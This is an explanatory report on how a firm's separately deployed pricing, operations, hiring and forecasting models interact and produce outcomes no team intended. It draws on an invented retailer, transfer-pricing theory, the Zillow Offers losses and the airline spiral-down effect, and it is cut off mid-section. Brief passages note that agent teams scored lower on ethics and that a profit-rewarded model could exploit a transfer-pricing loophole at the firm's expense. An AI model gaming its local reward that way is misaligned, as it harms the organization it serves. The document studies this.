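# Unintended behavior from many separately deployed AI models inside one organization

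## How do a firm's separate models come to affect one another?

Large companies run much of their daily business through models, which are programs that predict or decide something, such as the price of a sofa or which applicants get an interview. Some models learn from data and others follow rules that people wrote. Different teams usually build them at different times and for different purposes, but the models act on the same customers, workers, stock and money. They can therefore affect one another even if nobody connected them, and the firm as a whole can behave in ways that no team intended.

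A single firm can run thousands of models. Uber's *From predictive to generative AI* reports that the ride and delivery company had more than 5,000 models in production across about 400 active projects. Firms have also begun to use agents, which are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that take actions over many steps towards a goal someone gave them. Uber had more than 1,500 agents active each month in 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*.

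### One promotion, four models

Calder, an invented retailer, sells household goods online from its own warehouse. Four teams each run one model. The pricing model sets discounts, and its team judges it by each product's profit over the season. The marketing model divides the advertising budget among products to get the most sales per dollar. The operations model forecasts orders, restocks the warehouse and schedules its shifts to keep the cost per delivery low. The hiring model ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and its team wants vacancies filled fast.

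In October, Calder has 4,000 patio heaters in the warehouse and sells about 100 a week at $200. That is too many heaters, so the pricing model cuts the price to $150. It forecasts that the discount will raise sales to 400 a week and clear the stock in ten weeks.

Cheap heaters bring in a lot of sales per advertising dollar, so within days the marketing model moves budget to them from other products, and sales climb to 900 a week. The operations model's data doesn't mark these orders as the result of a temporary discount and a burst of advertising. After three weeks at this level, the model forecasts that sales will stay there, orders 5,000 more heaters for delivery in four weeks, and opens 60 night-shift jobs for packers. Because the vacancies are urgent, the hiring model puts the applicants most likely to start within days at the top of its list. People who must give notice to a current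 employer, or find childcare for the nights, move down the list.

Only 1,300 heaters now remain. When stock is low and sales are fast, a discount just reduces profit, so the pricing model raises the price back to $200. The advertising moves elsewhere and sales fall to 100 a week. Four weeks later, the 5,000 new heaters join the 900 still on the shelves. Calder now has 5,900 heaters, so the pricing model has a bigger surplus to discount than the 4,000 that prompted the sale. The operations model cuts the night shifts to keep down the cost per delivery, which leaves the new packers with few hours.

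Each team could defend what its model did at every step. Profit per product, sales per advertising dollar, cost per delivery and time to fill a vacancy are local objectives, which are measures that a team built one model to improve or uses to judge it. The pile of heaters, Calder's total profit and who got the packing jobs are firm-level outcomes, or results for the organization and the people it affects.

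An interaction is a case in which the effect of one model depends on what another model does. Heater sales show it in numbers. With the pricing and marketing models both frozen at their September settings, Calder sells 100 a week. If only the pricing model is free to act, sales rise to 400. If only the marketing model is free, they stay at 100, because full-price heaters earn too little per advertising dollar to attract more budget. With both free, sales reach 900. The part that belongs to neither model alone is

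900 − 400 − 100 + 100 = 500 heaters a week.

Interactions between models can produce emergent behavior. Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* uses the term for unexpected behavior of a complex system that is hard to predict from the behavior of its components. For a firm's models, a slightly narrower sense is useful: behavior of the whole set that no model was designed to produce and that testing each model alone does not reveal. To identify it, we can ask whether the behavior would disappear if the firm ran the models one at a time, with the others held at their old settings. Calder's second pile of heaters would disappear. If the hiring model marked down everyone from one part of town, in quiet months as well as busy ones, it would still do so under those conditions, so the fault would be an ordinary defect in one model. In many cases, the behavior would shrink but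 not disappear.

### Four channels

Models can affect one another through their outputs, the people they act on, a shared resource, and the data they learn from. Calder's promotion involved all four channels, and real firms have described each.

The easiest to see is a link that engineers made on purpose, with one model's output serving as another's input. At the fashion retailer Zalando, as Birr, Huelden and colleagues report in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026), a model forecasts the daily sales of each article at each possible discount during a sale. An optimizer then picks the discount *d* that maximizes

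LTP(*d*) + α · NMV(*d*),

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is revenue after returns and sales tax, and α is a weight that managers choose. The two goals pull apart. Revenue now favors deep discounts and an empty warehouse, while long-term profit may favor keeping the article and selling it later for more. The forecaster has no information about future stock, so it can predict sales of items that the warehouse will not have, and the engineers therefore cap the forecast at current stock. The optimizer also relies on predicted return rates, on cost forecasts and on an estimate of future profit from a separate weekly pricing system. An error in any of these ends up in the price. Zalando's engineers planned for this, and across 23 controlled trials the new system raised profit by about 6%. Links of this kind often pay. They become dangerous when one team's assumptions (that stock is unlimited,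 say) pass to another team that has not heard of them.

Models can affect one another through shared customers, even without a data link. By the end of 2020, the marketing, city operations and product teams behind Uber Eats, the company's food delivery service, were sending billions of push notifications a month. Uber (2022) wrote that customers received messages within minutes or hours of one another, many of them conflicting, and that marketing staff each spent upwards of 15 extra hours a week resolving the conflicts by hand. The conflicts arose from ordinary campaigns and did not require machine learning, but Uber's remedy used it. Uber put a central scheduler between the teams and the customer's phone. A learned model estimates the chance that the customer will order within 24 hours for each waiting message and each possible time. The scheduler then picks the combination with the highest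 total, within limits such as two messages a day. In early experiments, fewer customers opted out. Models can also affect one another through shared workers. At Calder, the hiring model selects the packers and the operations model sets how many hours they get.

Uber's system also checks whether enough delivery drivers are available just before it sends a message. Drivers are limited, like stock, an advertising budget or computing capacity, and whatever one model uses up is unavailable to the others. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Huge-Scale Assortment Optimization with Customer Choice*, examined this effect using one day's data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, covering 1,000 popular products and 38,746 customers. They computed which recommendations would earn the most from the available stock, first jointly for the whole market and then for separate segments drawing on the same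 stock. Expected revenue was about 45% lower with five segments than with joint optimization, and about 78% lower with fifty. The rate at which recommendations exceeded the stock rose from 0.39% under joint optimization to 2.18% with fifty segments.

Every segment had the same objective, revenue, so their goals did not conflict. A joint calculation puts a price on scarcity, because a unit sold now can't be sold to a later customer, but the separate calculations set that price at effectively zero. The 78% loss was computed, not measured in a live trial, and the authors attribute part of it to estimation errors that accumulate as the number of segments grows, so it is not a reliable estimate of what other firms would lose.

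Finally, models can affect one another through training data, because most learned models train on records of past events that other models (or people) helped bring about. For example, grocers put discount stickers on food that is about to expire. If the forecasting model counts those sales as normal demand, it forecasts too much, the store orders too much, and more food nears its date and gets discounted. Winkelmann, Elbracht and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables*, studied a large European grocer that tries to break this cycle with a rule of thumb that counts a fixed share of discounted sales as normal demand. In data from 676 stores, about 92% of products sold above their estimated baseline on days with discounts. The extra sales per discounted item varied from product to product, so one fixed share is unlikely to suit them all. The study measured only this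 lift in sales, not the rest of the cycle. Whether such loops settle down or grow depends on details of training.

### The vocabulary of hidden debt

Much of the language for these effects comes from engineers at Google. Technical debt is a software engineer's metaphor for the extra work that building something in a hurry creates later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that machine learning creates a kind of debt that can't be found by reading the code, because it lies in the relations between systems. They were considering firms that run dozens or hundreds of models at once, and their list of unsolved problems included how to divide resources among models with different business priorities.

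A feedback loop occurs when a model's output changes the data it later receives or the conditions it later operates in. The loop is direct when a model helps select its own future training data. If Calder's hiring model trains only on people whom Calder hired on its advice, it never gets evidence about anyone else. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagined a web page on which one system picks products and another picks related reviews. Better product choices change which reviews visitors click, the review system adapts to those clicks, and the new reviews change how visitors respond to the products. Because this loop runs through visitors' behavior, an engineer could study every declared data connection at the firm without finding it.

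Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. Suppose Calder's operations team saves its demand forecast to a shared folder, and somebody in marketing feeds the file into the advertising model. Every change to the forecast then also changes the advertising, and the operations team has no reason to check the advertising for effects. Sculley and colleagues recommended access restrictions or formal service agreements, because engineers under deadline pressure will otherwise use whichever signal is most convenient.

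A correction cascade begins when a firm has a model *m* for one problem and needs a model for a slightly different one. Instead of training a new model from scratch, a team trains a small model *m*′ to correct *m*'s output. Later, another team trains *m*″ to correct *m*′. Each new model learns to correct the errors of the one before it. If the first team then fixes some of those errors, the later models keep correcting for them, and the final output gets worse. The firm can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model harms the whole system.

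The paper's best-known phrase, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", originally referred to the inputs of a single model. If the distribution of one input shifts, the weights on all the others may change when the model is next trained. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a threshold or the way the data is sampled. When one model's output is another's input, a change made by one team can affect another team's model. This dependence, in which changing one model alters how well another works, is called entanglement. Because of it, fixing an error in one model can make another perform worse. Suppose Calder's demand forecast has run 10% too high for a year, and the restocking program has learned to order correspondingly less. If the forecasting team fixes the error, the restocking program will still make the same reduction, and Calder will start running out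 of stock.

The slogan is too strong if taken literally, since many changes have no noticeable effect anywhere else. The paper also doesn't measure how often changes do have such effects, and relies on the experience of engineers at one company. A newer paper from Google, *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows how entanglement can delay improvements. YouTube's ranking models predict viewers' reactions to videos, and later models learn from those predictions how to weigh them in the final recommendation. When engineers add a new kind of prediction to the main ranking model, the later models receive an input they have never trained on. Hundreds of experimental versions of the ranking models may be running at once, and the active ones need the same addition before the later models can depend on it. This can delay a proven improvement for months. To reduce the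 delay, the engineers attached each new prediction as a small add-on that cannot alter the shared parts of the model, and defined it in one central place for all versions. This cut the experimental cycle from several weeks to days.

YouTube's engineers could do this because they knew which models fed which. Links that run through customers, stock or old data are harder to monitor. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and listed feedback loops and downstream consumers among the main operational risks. None of the sources covered an entire production system, from its data to the business process it supports, let alone several systems affecting one another.

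### One firm, separate jobs

Models at rival firms also affect one another. Sculley and colleagues' other example of a hidden loop is a pair of stock-market models at two investment companies, where a bug in one changes what the other bids and buys. Nobody has authority over both of those models, whereas this report covers models inside a single organization, where somebody does. Calder's managers could tell the pricing team to send its discount calendar to operations, but they could not give that order to a competitor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction for AI agents. It uses the term "singular governance" when one organization governs every agent in a system, as opposed to several organizations under agreed rules or an open environment with no central authority.

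A firm may not coordinate its models even when it can. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that business units tend to automate their own work independently. Objectives that make sense individually can produce a poor joint result, even under common management. Coordination is also computationally difficult. Zhu and colleagues had to devise a new algorithm because the joint problem, with millions of customer choices, was too large for ordinary methods, and such problems are usually split up. The system can also extend beyond the firm's control, as when a customer uses their own AI agent to deal with the firm's service agent.

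Reid and colleagues talked with a selection of companies in mid-2026 and concluded that organizations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. Agents that worked for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. In an agent team, by contrast, designers give several agents a common task to work on together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on consultancy and software tasks, and on average the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Separately deployed agents have no common task or design, so this evidence applies to them only by analogy.

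## Why can every model meet its target while the firm does worse?

Calder's heater sale went wrong through delays and misread sales records, but two models with accurate data and no delays can still cost a firm more than half its profit. This can happen when the best setting for each model depends on the other's setting, and neither team's measure counts its model's effect on the other team.

### Two models and a lamp

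Suppose Calder also sells a garden lamp. Weekly sales *q* depend on the price *p*, in dollars, and on a service level *s*, which stands for faster delivery and better packing:

*q* = 100 − *p* + *s*.

A dollar off the price brings in one more order a week, and so does one more point of service. Each lamp costs Calder $40 to buy and ship. Service costs a further *s*² dollars a week, so each extra point costs more than the last. Weekly profit is

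(*p* − 40)*q* − *s*².

The pricing model sets *p* to maximize revenue, *pq*. The operations model sets *s* to minimize total cost, 40*q* + *s*². More service costs money directly and attracts orders that each cost $40 to fill, so total cost is lowest at *s* = 0. Revenue is then *p*(100 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 50. Calder sells 50 lamps, takes in $2,500, spends $2,000 and earns a profit of $500.

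Now one program chooses both settings to maximize profit. For any service level, the best price is *p* = 70 + *s*/2, because better service lets Calder charge more. For any price, the best service level is *s* = (*p* − 40)/2, because at that level the last point of service costs as much as Calder earns on the order it attracts. Only *p* = 80 and *s* = 20 satisfy both equations, so Calder sells 40 lamps and makes a profit of $1,200.

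| What the models maximize or minimize | Price | Service | Lamps sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing: revenue; operations: cost | $50 | 0 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Pricing: profit; operations: cost | $70 | 0 | 30 | $2,100 | $1,200 | $900 |
| Pricing: revenue; operations: profit (rounded) | $53 | 6.7 | 53 | $2,844 | $2,178 | $667 |
| Both: profit | $80 | 20 | 40 | $3,200 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

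Neither team does worse under the joint solution, because revenue is $700 higher than under the local objectives and cost is the same. If the price were $82 and service stayed at 20, both teams would do better than they do now, with revenue of $3,116 and a cost of $1,920.

The models stay where they are because neither can reach the joint solution alone. If the pricing model tries $80 while service is at zero, sales drop to 20 lamps and revenue to $1,600. If the operations model tries 20 points of service while the price is $50, orders rise to 70 and cost to $3,200. A model that experiments with its own setting and keeps only changes that improve its own score will return to its original setting each time. Economists call this pair of settings a Nash equilibrium. Starting the models at the joint solution wouldn't help. With service at 20, the pricing model could raise revenue to $3,600 by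 cutting the price to $60. With the price at $80, the operations model could cut cost to $800 by dropping service to zero.

An engineer might notice that revenue is a poor objective, since it ignores the $40, and correct only the pricing model. Profit then rises by $400 to $900, which is still $300 less than the firm would earn with both models corrected. Revenue also falls by $400, so a manager who still watches the old target will think the correction has failed. Correcting only the operations model raises profit by $167 to $667. Correcting both models raises profit by $700, which is $133 more than the sum of the separate gains. That $133 is an interaction in the same sense as the extra heater sales.

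Judging operations by cost per order would not change the result, because that cost, 40 + *s*²/*q*, is also lowest at *s* = 0. The size of the loss depends on the invented numbers. If service had no effect on demand, correcting the pricing model would recover the whole loss.

### Giving both models the same goal

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share one goal but have different information. Their team theory covers what each member should observe, whom they should tell and how they should act on what they know. It separates conflicting objectives from missing information, two problems that are easy to confuse in a firm that runs many models.

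For the lamp, a shared objective is enough. If both models maximize profit and take turns adjusting only their own settings, the price goes to $70, service to 15, the price to $77.50, service to 18.75, and so on towards $80 and 20. Calder needs no central program, but each model needs information it didn't need before. The pricing model needs the unit cost and the current service level. The operations model needs the profit on each lamp and an estimate of how many orders a point of service attracts. That estimate is the hardest to get, because Calder may have to vary its service on purpose to measure the effect.

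Taking turns works here because profit has a single smooth peak. If it had two, the models could settle on the lower one, where neither could raise profit by moving alone, even though they shared a goal.

Team theory also gives a way to calculate what a message is worth. Suppose the 100 in the demand equation is 80 in half the weeks and 120 in the others, and only the pricing model's data shows which. Under the old local objectives, profit averages $600 a week. If the models share profit as their objective but operations gets no message about demand, the best plan is to keep service at 20 and vary the price, which earns $1,300 on average. Telling the operations model about demand each week raises the average to $1,333. Calder should therefore fix the objectives first, and build the data link only if it costs less than $33 a week. In a business where service had to match demand closely, the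 message could be worth far more.

Firms mostly reward division managers for their own division's results, according to *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius, 2009). Paying every manager from the whole firm's profit would help, but it isn't ideal because it weakens each manager's reason to work hard on the division's other projects. A model has no effort to withhold, so a shared objective should be easier to give to software than to people. But Calder's total profit changes from week to week for hundreds of reasons, so the effect of a model that sets delivery speeds for lamps would be hard to detect. Profit on lamps is a more practical objective, provided that lamps don't affect the sales of many other products.

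### Putting a price on what passes between them

A firm can instead let each division maximize its own profit but charge it a transfer price for what it takes from other divisions. Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) gives the classic rule, which is to set this price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The producing division lists how much it would produce at each internal price, and the buying division picks a quantity. When the price equals marginal cost, the quantity that is best for the buying division is also best for the firm.

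*The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing* (Enzer, 1975) describes a loophole in the rule. If the cost of another unit rises with output, the buying division can order a little less, which lowers the internal price of everything it buys and increases its own profit at the firm's expense. Headquarters can prevent this only by more or less dictating the quantity, which defeats the purpose of letting divisions decide. A learning model rewarded for its division's profit could find the same loophole by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

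Hirshleifer's rule also assumes that the divisions are otherwise independent, which isn't true for the lamp. If Calder charges the pricing model $40 for every lamp, the model will maximize (*p* − 40)*q*, exactly as if an engineer had corrected its objective. The operations model gets back the $40 it spends on each lamp, so service is its only remaining cost, and it keeps service at zero. Profit is $900. Calder could raise the charge above $40 to give operations a reason to attract orders, but the pricing model would then treat each lamp as more expensive than it is and set the price too high. No single charge can correct both decisions. The best one is about $57, which brings profit to about $1,029.

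Pekgun, Griffin and Keskinocak (2008), in *Coordination of marketing and production for price and leadtime decisions*, studied a firm with nearly the same problem. It makes goods to order, and its customers care about both the price and the lead time, which is the wait the firm quotes them. Marketing sets the price and production sets the lead time. The doctoral thesis behind this work, Pekgun-Cakmak's *An Analysis of Pricing and Leadtime Policies within the Marketing/Operations Interface* (2007), compares this arrangement with having a single decision-maker set both. When the departments decide separately, prices are lower, waits are longer, demand is higher and profit is lower. The lamp likewise has a lower price, worse service, more sales and less profit.

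The thesis's solution combines a transfer price with a bonus that gives each department a fraction of the firm's total revenue. A similar contract works for the lamp. Calder charges the pricing model $40 a lamp, credits that money to operations, and gives operations a bonus equal to half of revenue. At a price of $80, each extra order is then worth $40 to operations after costs, so the operations model raises service to 20. The pricing model responds by setting the price at $80, and Calder makes its $1,200. The two scores add up to more than the actual profit, but this doesn't matter because they are only numbers for the models to maximize, not wages Calder has to pay.

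To know that the right bonus is half, Calder needs the demand equation and both kinds of cost, and with those it could calculate the best price and service directly. Internal prices in ordinary firms have the same weakness. According to Baldenius, headquarters typically doesn't know each product's marginal cost, and divisions that supply the cost figures tend to inflate them. Negotiation between divisions often does better because it draws on what both sides know. Adding a nonfinancial measure to each division's profit target can also help. At Calder that might be a minimum delivery speed, although somebody would still have to know roughly where to set it.

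Rough coordination may be good enough. *The Coordination of Pricing and Scheduling Decisions* compares independent decisions with several degrees of cooperation. In one, the people setting prices use only the general knowledge of production schedules that a marketing department usually has, and even that brought a significant benefit. Competition can increase the firm's losses from making these decisions separately. When Pekgun-Cakmak added a rival firm to the model, intense price competition led sales staff with revenue targets to cut prices further, especially where the firm had plenty of capacity.

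These results are about idealized firms, in which people make the decisions. They explain why separate objectives can make a firm do worse, but not by how much in practice. Researchers have, however, measured conflict between product rankers at the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

### When a better model makes the system worse

The lamp models do their jobs perfectly, but the jobs themselves are the problem. A firm can also do worse when a team improves one model. Retraining the restocking program could prevent the shortages that followed Calder's corrected demand forecast, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining is not always enough.

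Suppose model *w* uses the output of model *v*. A team replaces *v* with *v*′, which makes smaller errors on *v*'s own test. The teams downstream then retrain their models on the new output, so that *w* becomes *w*′. Wu and colleagues call the change a self-defeating improvement if, even after this retraining, at least one downstream model does worse on its own test than before:

error(*v*′) ≤ error(*v*), but error(*w*′) > error(*w*).

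To explain how this can happen, they compare *w* with the best model that anyone could build for the same task, and divide the gap into three parts:

excess error of *w* = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error comes from information that *v* discards and no downstream model can recover. Suppose *v* turns photographs of animals into lists of numbers, and another team's model uses those numbers to tell dog breeds apart. If engineers train *v* to separate cats from dogs more sharply, it may give all dogs nearly the same numbers. *v* then scores better on its own test, but the breed model can no longer tell the breeds apart.

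Approximation error arises when *v* has kept the information but *w* is too simple a kind of model to use it. For example, *w* may only be able to separate two groups with a straight line when the new output requires a curve. Estimation error arises when *w* is flexible enough but has too few training examples to find the right curve. More data can reduce estimation error and a more flexible *w* can reduce approximation error, but neither can restore information that *v* has discarded.

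If a model *w* has two upstream sources that tend to make opposite errors, *w* can learn to cancel them out, and removing the errors from one source can then make *w* perform worse. Improving one source can also make it agree so closely with the other that *w* no longer benefits from having both.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use, using KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. One model compares images from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates how far each point shifts from one image to the other. Nearer objects shift more, so the shifts yield a three-dimensional map. Separate models then search the map for cars and for pedestrians.

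The first model was originally trained to minimize errors in distance. The new version was trained to minimize errors in the shift itself, the same measure the researchers used to test it, and its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But car detection got worse. Average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one type of detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another. For pedestrians, the first type's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The second type's score barely changed, from 43.0 to 43.1, but its score on a view from above fell from 50.5 to 48.3.

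The likely cause for cars is upstream error. Most cars in the scenes are fairly far away, and the new version had traded accuracy on distant points for accuracy on near ones. As with the lamp, a team's measure rewarded something the next stage didn't need.

The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new map was more accurate. But the detector was trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier examples of distant ones seem to have interfered with how it learned to recognize pedestrians. Wu and colleagues checked this by removing the distant pedestrians from the training data. The new map then beat the old one, by 34.2 to 30.5 with the first type of detector and by 46.1 to 44.1 with the other. This is good evidence that the distant pedestrians caused the problem, but removing them was only a partial fix, because the first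 type's 34.2 is no better than the 34.4 it had scored before anyone changed the map.

These detectors are now old, the losses for cars were about one point, and the experiment used a single dataset. It proves that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not how often they do. The definition and the three kinds of error don't depend on the age of the detectors, and they apply equally when one language model's text becomes another's input. Wu and colleagues suggest calibration as one precaution. This means adjusting a model's output so that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If *v* and *v*′ are both calibrated, a downstream model has less to readjust to. YouTube's add-ons are a stricter precaution because they leave the old predictions unchanged.

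### Zillow Offers

In 2021, the American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a business that depended on a pricing model. The business, Zillow Offers, had been buying, renovating and reselling houses since 2018. Its pricing and operations depended on each other much as they do at Calder. Each accepted offer gave the renovation staff another house to repair, and Zillow had to hold houses for longer when repairs were delayed.

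Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On October 18 it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, which Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 attributes to limits on renovation and operating capacity. By early November it had about 9,800 homes to sell and another 8,200 under contract to buy (Fortune, 2021).

On November 2 the board decided to close Zillow Offers, the company's home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of the company's workforce. Zillow Group (2021) also announced a write-down of about $304 million, because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

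Zillow mainly blamed forecasting error. On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the business had to predict house prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold, but went from a gain of about 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had missed in both directions, during a pandemic and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Zillow Group later reported that fourth-quarter losses on its stock of homes were lower than it had estimated in November.

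Investors suing the company give a different account. Their complaint, published by the law firm KTMC (2026), alleges that managers overrode the model because they thought its low offers were causing them to miss volume targets. According to the court rulings in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, the investors allege that managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's offers under a program called Project Ketchup, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The courts recited these claims without deciding whether they were true. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual additions until after the closure, so their existence doesn't seem to be in dispute. Bloomberg's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* also reported that the company had adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers and won more houses than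 it could handle. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026).

The gain could have turned into a loss because prices became harder to predict, or because managers began to bid more after two profitable quarters.

There is also good evidence that purchasing and operations interfered with each other. Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said on the call that "we overestimated our ability to quickly scale operations". The division's third-quarter revenue was $1.2 billion, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, and Zillow Group blamed the shortfall mainly on limits on renovation and resale. A backlog also makes forecasting errors more expensive, because the company has to predict prices further ahead when houses wait longer for renovation. Barton told investors that longer holding times would increase the company's exposure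 to price changes.

The allegations about renovation are the most similar to the lamp example. According to the complaint, under Project Ketchup Zillow also cut the rates it paid its contractors and the amount of work in each job. Many contractors then did less work for Zillow or turned it down, and the backlog grew. If that is right, Zillow was buying more houses while cutting what it spent on preparing them for sale.

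This interaction explains the October pause well but the write-downs only in part. With unlimited renovation capacity and the same offers, Zillow would have resold the houses sooner and perhaps caught more of the rise in prices, but it would still have overpaid for many of them. With accurate offers and the same backlog, revenue would have arrived late and holding costs would have risen, but the write-downs would probably have been much smaller. Zillow's filings don't show how much of the loss came from each cause, and its renovation work depended on contractors and managers, so the case is weak evidence about two models interfering with each other. If the investors are right about the bidding, even a more accurate pricing model might not have saved the business, because managers with the same volume targets could have overridden it too.

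## What happens when models learn from data that other models have shaped?

Calder ordered 5,000 unneeded heaters because its operations model learned from sales that a discount and extra advertising had raised for a few weeks. Such mistakes can build on one another if models keep retraining on records that other models keep changing. A well-studied example is the spiral-down effect at airlines, where forecasts of demand for expensive tickets can lead an airline to sell more cheap ones, flight after flight.

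### Seats for late bookers

An airline usually sells identical seats at several fares. Every cheap ticket risks leaving no seat for a later customer who would have paid more, so the airline protects some seats, which means that it stops selling the cheap fare once only that many remain. In 1972 Ken Littlewood of British Overseas Airways Corporation published a rule for choosing the number. Let *f*₂ be the cheap fare, *f*₁ the full fare and *D* the number of customers who will want a full-fare ticket. The airline should protect a *y*th seat as long as

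P(*D* ≥ *y*) ≥ *f*₂ / *f*₁.

Selling that seat now brings in *f*₂ for certain, while holding it back brings in *f*₁ only if at least *y* full-fare customers turn up. With fares of $100 and $300, the airline should protect another seat whenever the chance of selling it at full fare is at least one in three. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) uses a rule of the same form to decide how many premium-cabin seats an airline should release to economy passengers.

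A forecasting model estimates *D* from past sales, and an allocation model applies the rule. Neither has to involve machine learning, since simple statistics and a fixed formula are enough. The rule wrongly assumes that demand for full-fare tickets doesn't depend on whether cheap ones are on sale. In reality, many travelers who would pay the full fare will buy a cheap ticket if one is available.

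In a simple example, an airline sells 100 seats on a flight at fares of $100 and $300. Sixty customers would pay $300 but choose the $100 fare if it is available. Another sixty will pay only $100, and the two groups arrive evenly mixed. The forecasting model predicts that demand for the $300 fare will equal the number of $300 tickets sold on the last flight. The allocation model reserves that many seats for the $300 fare, which is the number Littlewood's rule gives when a forecast is certain.

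Suppose the airline starts by protecting 60 seats, the true number of customers willing to pay $300. It sells 40 cheap tickets, 20 of them to flexible customers. The other 40 flexible customers find the cheap fare closed and pay the full fare. The forecasting model now has a record of 40 full-fare sales, so the airline protects only 40 seats on the next flight, and more of the flexible customers get the cheap fare.

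| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets | Full-fare tickets | Empty seats | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 25 | 5 | $14,500 |
| 4 (average) | 25 | 75 | 22.5 | 2.5 | $14,250 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | $14,000 |

Each forecast exactly matches the sales it was based on. Its error on the next flight also shrinks, from 20 tickets to 10, 5 and 2.5, and the planes fill up. A manager who watched forecast accuracy and empty seats would see steady improvement while revenue fell. The best policy here is never to offer the cheap fare. Forty seats would then be empty, but 60 customers would pay $300 each, for a total of $18,000.

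If the airline froze the forecast at 60, protection and revenue would stay where they started. If it froze protection at 60 and let the forecasting model retrain, the forecast would drop to 40 but revenue would still be $16,000. Revenue falls only when the two models interact, so the decline counts as emergent behavior, even though only one of them learns.

### When protection falls, and when it rises

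Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyzed the loop in general. Some of their customers want only full-fare tickets, some want only cheap ones, and some buy the cheapest ticket on sale. After flight *k*, the forecasting model turns the full-fare sales so far into an estimated distribution of demand, *Ĥₖ*. The allocation model then picks the protection level *Lₖ* at which

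*Ĥₖ*(*Lₖ*) = 1 − *f*₂ / *f*₁,

which is Littlewood's rule in another form. Full-fare sales on the next flight depend on *Lₖ*, but the forecasting model treats them as if they didn't. Cooper and his coauthors proved theorems about where this process ends up. It often goes down, but not always.

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) restates several of their results. In the simplest case, every customer is flexible and the same number turn up for each flight. Even then, the same two models can produce opposite results on different routes, depending on whether customers outnumber seats. If there are fewer customers than seats, protection falls until everybody buys the cheap fare. If there are more, protection rises until everybody pays the full fare, which is the best possible result.

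Eijken gives the example of a flight with 60 seats, 50 flexible customers and fares of 400 and 100. The airline starts by reserving the ideal number of seats for the higher fare, and revenue is 20,000. By the 257th flight, which a daily route would reach in less than nine months, revenue has fallen to 5,000. The forecasting model uses all its past data, so each drop in the number of reserved seats takes about four times as many flights as the one before, and for most of that time nothing seems to change.

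The forecasting method can also affect which way protection levels spiral. In one stylized case, full-fare sales equal the protection level on average. If the forecasting model assumes that demand follows a normal distribution, the protection level spirals down when the cheap fare is more than half the full fare and up when it is less than half. If the model assumes an exponential distribution, the threshold is about 37%. An engineer choosing between the two distributions would have no obvious reason to consider the direction of a spiral.

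Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference paper with the same title as the later article, simulated a 100-seat flight whose cheap fare was 70% of the full fare. The best protection level was 95 seats. An airline that misunderstood its customers but never updated its forecast would have protected 70. An airline with the same misunderstanding that started by protecting 100 seats and learned from each flight's sales ended up at the worst possible level, far worse than if it had never updated its forecast.

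These cases are deliberately extreme. In Eijken's own simulation, with a mixture of customers, one forecasting method lost about 7% of revenue within five flights. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulated the same kind of slide in stock control, where a forecast that ignores shortages keeps lowering the stock, but noted that any inventory manager would step in before things got so bad. That objection is fair for a few important products, but weaker for a firm whose models set stock levels for a hundred thousand products. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still treats the spiral as a danger for airlines. This evidence all comes from proofs and simulations, so it doesn't establish how much money real airlines have lost.

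### Recovering the missing demand

The airline's sales records don't identify customers who couldn't get a seat or customers who bought a cheap ticket but would have paid more. Correcting for the first gap doesn't necessarily correct for the second.

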